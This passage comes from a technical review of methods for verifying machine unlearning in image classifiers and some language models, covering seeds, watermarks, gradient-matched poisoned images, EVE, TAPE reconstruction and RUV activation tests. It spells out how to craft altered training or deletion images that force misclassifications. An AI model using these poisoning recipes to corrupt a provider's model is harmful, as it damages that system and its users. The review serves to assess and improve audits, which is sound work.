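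A seeded photograph is closer to a genuine sample than a cat labelled "ship", because the classifier can still learn from it what a cat looks like. But in the experiments that compared unlearning methods, all the samples to be erased carried the same kind of seed. The network could learn this pattern from the whole group, much as it learns a rule about four white pixels. It could also lose the pattern while keeping the details that identify one particular cat.

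*SMS* offers an argument from information theory against this possibility. To redraw a picture, the network's internal representation z must hold far more information than a class label does. The argument concludes that once the seed has gone, the information about the label must have gone too. But the information in z about a photograph x and its seed s has two parts:

I(z; x, s) = I(z; s) + I(z; x | s)

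If the seed has disappeared, the first term is small, but the second term, which covers everything else about the photograph, can stay as large as before. A network can also represent many details of a photograph it never trained on, so neither term measures what the network's parameters retain from training.

The seed also disappeared after approximate unlearning, but the experiments did not compare how the unlearned model and a retrained model handle the erased photographs. The only other tests included for comparison were one trigger method and membership inference, and all three datasets consist of small images or faces.

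For language models, the mark can go into the text, as in *WaterDrum* (Lu, Niu and colleagues, 2025), which uses watermarks in the data to measure unlearning. Zhou and colleagues group it with triggers and seeds as a method that needs a signal planted in advance. A watermark that runs through a whole document is harder to separate from the content than a trigger in a few extra documents. A model could still stop reproducing the watermark while retaining facts from the document, so a watermark-based score needs the same comparison with a retrained model.

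### Side effects on other photographs

Deleting training images can also change how a model classifies photographs outside the forget set. *Really Unlearned?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses this effect by pairing a group of faintly altered training images with one ordinary test image. The altered images keep their correct labels, but a model trained on them misclassifies the test image. If the provider removes the altered images, the model should classify the test image correctly again.

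To find suitable alterations, the user minimises

φ = 1 − (g_target · g_altered) / (‖g_target‖ · ‖g_altered‖)

The vector g_altered is the average gradient of the loss on the altered images with their correct labels. The vector g_target is the gradient of the loss on the test image with a chosen wrong label. When φ is close to 0, the two gradients point in almost the same direction, so each training step that fits the altered images also moves the model toward the wrong label for the test image. Witches' Brew, the targeted attack in Pawelczyk and colleagues' study, steers training in a similar way.

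Xu and colleagues tested the method on five small image datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with two types of network. With 5% of the training images altered, the models misclassified all the chosen test images. After retraining without the altered images, the models classified all the chosen test images correctly.

The user needs only query access but must know the model's architecture and alter the images before training. On CIFAR-10, 5% of the training set is 2,500 images, 50 times as many as the user plants in the running example. The method may also be less dependable than the perfect results suggest, since Witches' Brew failed for most of the photographs that Pawelczyk and colleagues tried. Xu and colleagues tested unlearning only by retraining, so it is unclear how approximate unlearning would affect the result for the paired image.

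The paired image is a new proxy. A correct answer shows that the altered images no longer change the model's decision on that one image. It does not directly measure how those images, or the user's unaltered ones, affect anything else.

Xu and colleagues also looked for naturally occurring pairs, which would avoid planting anything. They used influence functions, which can also trace a wrong answer back to poisoned training data, to predict how removing one training image would change the loss on a test image. A large predicted fall means the training image was harming the model's answer. For each of five misclassified MNIST test images, they removed the training image with the most harmful score and retrained the model. In all five cases, the loss fell sharply and the retrained model classified the test image correctly. Removing a random image instead had no such effect.

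This experiment comes closest in the study to testing genuine influence, because it uses unaltered training images and a retrained model. There are two reasons for caution. The published formula begins with a minus sign, which would reverse the meaning of the score. Also, the "harmful" images shown for a 5 that the model had read as a 6 were themselves labelled 5, and one would expect such images to help. On CIFAR-10, removing the selected images did not reduce the loss. Xu and colleagues suggest that the dataset may lack images that are unusual enough, or that the formula's assumptions fail for complex networks.

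*EVE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) moves the alteration from training to the deletion request. The user sends the provider slightly altered copies of the photographs to be deleted, choosing the alterations by minimising the same kind of φ, but with gradients of the unlearning loss. Running the provider's unlearning algorithm on these copies also pushes the model towards wrong answers for a set of target photographs, which the model has never seen and classifies correctly before the deletion.

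The user then counts the errors on the targets and applies the same kind of threshold as Hu and colleagues, but to the error rate instead of the ASR. The error rate must be significantly higher than that of random guessing, which is 90% with ten classes. With 30 queries and a significance level of 0.05, the model must misclassify at least 29 of the 30 targets.

In the main experiments, the targets' error rate after unlearning was 100% on all four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA and STL-10, a small collection of photographs in ten classes. The deleted images made up 0.6% of the training set on CelebA and 2% on the others. Ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell slightly, from 79.98% to 79.35%.

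The user doesn't have to prepare anything before training, but must agree with the provider on the unlearning algorithm and compute gradients for the provider's model. A user who can only send queries would need to build a copy of the model first.

Excluding the time needed to train the model, EVE was faster than a trigger test on CIFAR-10 but slower on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, EVE took 3.93 seconds and the trigger added 14 seconds. The trigger method's reported total of 613 seconds includes training the model, which takes 599 seconds even without a test. On MNIST, EVE took 12.81 seconds and the trigger added about four.

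EVE fails the check against a retrained model by design. If the company retrains from scratch without the user's photographs, the altered copies never affect the new model, so it classifies nearly all the targets correctly. The user would then wrongly conclude that the company had ignored the request. The 100% error rate is itself far from what a retrained model would produce. Wang and colleagues therefore restrict EVE to approximate unlearning. There, a positive result is evidence that the provider ran the agreed algorithm on the copies, but it does not show how thoroughly that algorithm removes their influence.

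### Reconstructing the deleted photographs

*TAPE*, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, tries to recover the deleted samples from the change in the model. The user sends the same set of photographs to the model before and after the deletion and subtracts the answers:

δ = Y_before − Y_after

Each Y contains the model's probability for every class for every photograph. With 250 photographs and ten classes, δ has 2,500 entries. Wang and colleagues train a network, the reconstructor, to recover the deleted picture from δ.

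The reconstructor needs examples of known deletions to learn from, so the user imitates them. To imitate the deletion of one photograph x from a training set of n samples, the user changes the model's parameters θ in a single step that raises the loss on x:

θ_without x ≈ θ + 1/(n − 1) · ∇ℓ(x; θ)

The user repeats this for each local photograph, records the resulting δ and trains the reconstructor to recover the photograph from it. After the real deletion, the user feeds the observed δ to the reconstructor and compares the output X̂ with the deleted photograph X:

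similarity = (X̂ · X) / (‖X̂‖ · ‖X‖)

Another small network, the verifier, decides whether the two pictures match.

With sharded retraining on CIFAR-10, the similarity was 0.974 for one deleted image, and the verifier recognised 98.76% of deleted images. For 20 deleted images, the figures were 0.973 and 97.44%. The method did less well on STL-10, where the similarity for one image was 0.175 and the verifier was right 84% of the time. In other experiments, which used an approximate method and up to 100 deleted images, both measures fell as more images were deleted.

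The user needs the full probabilities from both versions of the model and has to know the unlearning algorithm. The formula for imitated deletions also uses the model's own parameters, which an outside user doesn't have. Wang and colleagues assume that the user can build a model with the same architecture, inferring its design from queries if necessary. A copy trained on other data would have different gradients, so the imitated deletions might not resemble the real deletion.

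The evaluation's high scores are hard to interpret, partly because cosine similarity can be high for pictures that have little in common. If a photograph's pixel values range from 0 to 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, its similarity to a plain grey rectangle is about 0.89. A score of 0.97 is therefore informative only when compared with the score of an unrelated picture, unless the pixel values were centred on zero first.

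The verifier's score has a similar limitation. It is the share of deleted images that the verifier recognises, without a corresponding rate for images that the provider only pretended to delete. To train the verifier, the user pairs each reconstruction with the deleted image as a positive example and with other images as negative ones. The verifier therefore learns to match images, but its training includes no cases in which nothing was deleted.

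With 20 deleted images, the user also has to split δ among them. Wang and colleagues do this in proportion to each image's gradient, which the user calculates from the image itself. The reconstructor may therefore receive some information about the images it is meant to reconstruct, along with the evidence from δ. This could help explain why similarity was almost the same for 20 images as for one.

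TAPE tests genuine samples more directly than a trigger does, since the user looks for traces of the photographs and leaves their labels alone. But in the full method, the user also alters the photographs before the deletion to make δ easier to read. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues varied the strength of the alteration while keeping an unaltered copy of every deleted image in the retain set. The test could hardly detect the deletion when the alterations were faint but became much more reliable when they were stronger, although the originals were still in the training data. In that setting, the score measured the removal of the alteration, and the original photographs could keep their full influence.

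Typical photographs are also a problem for this test, because a retrained model treats a photo of an ordinary dog almost exactly as the original model did. A perfect deletion therefore leaves little for the reconstructor to find, while a crude method that damages the model may change the outputs much more. Wang and colleagues interpret greater similarity as a sign that the model has lost more information about the deleted samples, but they do not check this against the gap to a retrained model. The study compared their test only with a trigger method.

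Zhou and colleagues later tested TAPE independently. It detected 93.1% of whole-class deletions and 89.8% of individual-sample deletions, averaged over six exact and approximate unlearning methods. They also found that tests based only on outputs can mislead, because a model's outputs can look as if it had unlearned the data even when its internal representation of that data has not changed.

### Comparing activations on matched photographs

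*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* proposes Representation Unlearning Verification (RUV), a test that needs no planted samples. The verifier runs the original and the unlearned model on the same unmodified photographs and records their activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. For requests to delete individual samples, RUV uses the activations from every main block of layers except the last one before the classifier. For requests to delete whole classes, it uses only that last block.

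RUV calculates four scores for each photograph:

- **Active units:** how much the set of active units, and the set of the most strongly active ones, has changed.
- **Position:** how far the photograph's activation vector has turned, measured as one minus the cosine similarity between the two models' vectors.
- **Neighbours:** how many of the photograph's ten nearest reference images have changed. If five of the ten stay, the two lists share five of 15 different images, and the score is 1 − 5/15 ≈ 0.67.
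- **Support:** how far the photograph has dropped in a ranking of closeness to reference images with the same label.

Any update to a model moves its activations, including harmless further training. RUV therefore compares the forget set with an equally large random sample of retained photographs. For requests to delete individual samples, it also matches the classes, so a forget set with five dogs and eight ships gets a control set with five retained dogs and eight retained ships. For each score j, the evidence is the difference between the two averages:

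G_j = average of score j on the forget set − average of score j on the control set

If the unlearning method shifted all dog photographs equally, the shift would cancel out. A positive G_j means that the deleted photographs shifted more than comparable retained ones.

To find out how large G_j could be by chance, the verifier pools the two sets and randomly reassigns the labels "deleted" and "retained", keeping the number of samples from each class in each set the same. The verifier repeats this 1,000 times, recalculating all four differences each time. If the labels make no difference, the observed values should look like the shuffled ones.

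RUV then expresses each of the four differences in standard deviations of its shuffled values and takes the second largest. It accepts the deletion if this number exceeds about 95% of the corresponding numbers from the shuffles. One unusual score is not enough to pass, but a method that affects only two aspects of the representation can still pass. The test remains valid if the scores are correlated, because each shuffle applies to all four together.

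Zhou and colleagues tested RUV on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and FaceScrub, a collection of faces. They either removed a whole class or person, or a tenth of the training samples spread over all classes. The table shows how often RUV accepted deletions that had really been carried out:

| Unlearning method | Whole class or person | Individual samples |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 99.5% | 96.0% |
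| Sharded retraining | 99.3% | 95.6% |
| Four approximate methods | 98.2% to 99.1% | 93.7% to 95.2% |
| Average of all six | 98.9% | 94.9% |

Individual samples are harder because the model still trains on others from the same class. These requests are also closer to the user's situation.

In control experiments on CIFAR-10, RUV correctly rejected 94.7% of models that had trained further on all the data, and 93.7% of models that had unlearned a different set of samples. When Zhou and colleagues left out the matched photographs, overall accuracy for individual samples fell from 95.7% to 77.4%. RUV therefore relies heavily on the matching to distinguish a response to the request from a general change in the model.

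The method takes only 4.37 seconds on CIFAR-10, but it requires access that ordinary users don't have, though an auditor or regulator might obtain it. The provider has to run both models in an environment that reveals their activations, and the verifier has to trust that the reported activations are accurate. The verifier also needs retained training samples for comparison.

The small number of images is another obstacle. Each CIFAR-10 request in the main experiments covered 5,000 images. According to Zhou and colleagues' analysis, the standardised evidence grows with the square root of the number of images if the average response per image stays the same, so it would be only a tenth as strong with the user's 50 untouched photographs. For individual samples, the average scores after retraining were only about two standard deviations, and a tenth of that would be too small to distinguish from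 noise.

### Does passing mean resembling a retrained model?

An experiment with incomplete deletions provides some evidence that RUV follows the influence of genuine samples. Zhou and colleagues retrained CIFAR-10 models after removing only part of the requested data, then tested each model on the full request. For requests covering individual samples, the acceptance rates were:

| Share of the requested samples removed | Accepted by RUV |
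|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 3.7% |
| 75% | 64.7% |
| 100% | 96.1% |

All the samples were untouched, and the acceptance rate rose with the share removed from training. None of the other four designs has had a comparable test on unaltered photographs. But with this design, a company that kept a quarter of the data would still pass about two times in three. A good trigger could catch some of these cases, since in Sommer and colleagues' experiment the ASR was still 25% after 70% of the planted samples were removed.

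These models differed only in how much data Zhou and colleagues left out before retraining. With approximate unlearning, it is harder to tell whether a model that passes also treats the deleted samples as a retrained one would. Zhou and colleagues report accuracy on the forget set separately from RUV's acceptance rates, but comparing the two gives a rough check. The table shows results for requests to remove individual samples on CIFAR-100. SalUn adjusts the parameters that matter most for the forget set, and Amnesiac reverses stored training updates.

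| Method | Accuracy on the forget set | Difference from retraining | Accepted by RUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 74.9% | – | 95.7% |
| Sharded retraining | 75.4% | +0.5 points | 95.2% |
| SSD | 73.0% | −1.9 points | 93.2% |
| SCRUB | 70.7% | −4.2 points | 94.9% |
| SalUn | 68.7% | −6.2 points | 94.6% |
| Amnesiac | 64.0% | −10.9 points | 93.6% |

Among the approximate methods, SSD came closest to the retrained model's accuracy, yet RUV accepted it least often. The same was true on CIFAR-10 and FaceScrub. Amnesiac overshot by almost 11 points, and RUV still accepted it 93.6% of the time. The differences in acceptance are small, and average accuracy can hide errors on the most memorised samples, so SSD may have been less like retraining than it appears. But these results give no evidence that RUV accepts approximate methods more often when they behave more like retraining.

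This result is unsurprising given how RUV works. RUV measures how far the representations of the deleted photographs have moved from those in the original model, but does not compare them with those in a model retrained without the photographs. Its threshold sets a minimum for this movement but no maximum. A method that scrambles the representations can therefore pass as easily as one that makes them match a retrained model's.

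RUV also averages over the whole forget set. If most of the user's photographs moved far enough, the set could pass even though the model still recognised the dog in the raincoat almost as confidently as before.
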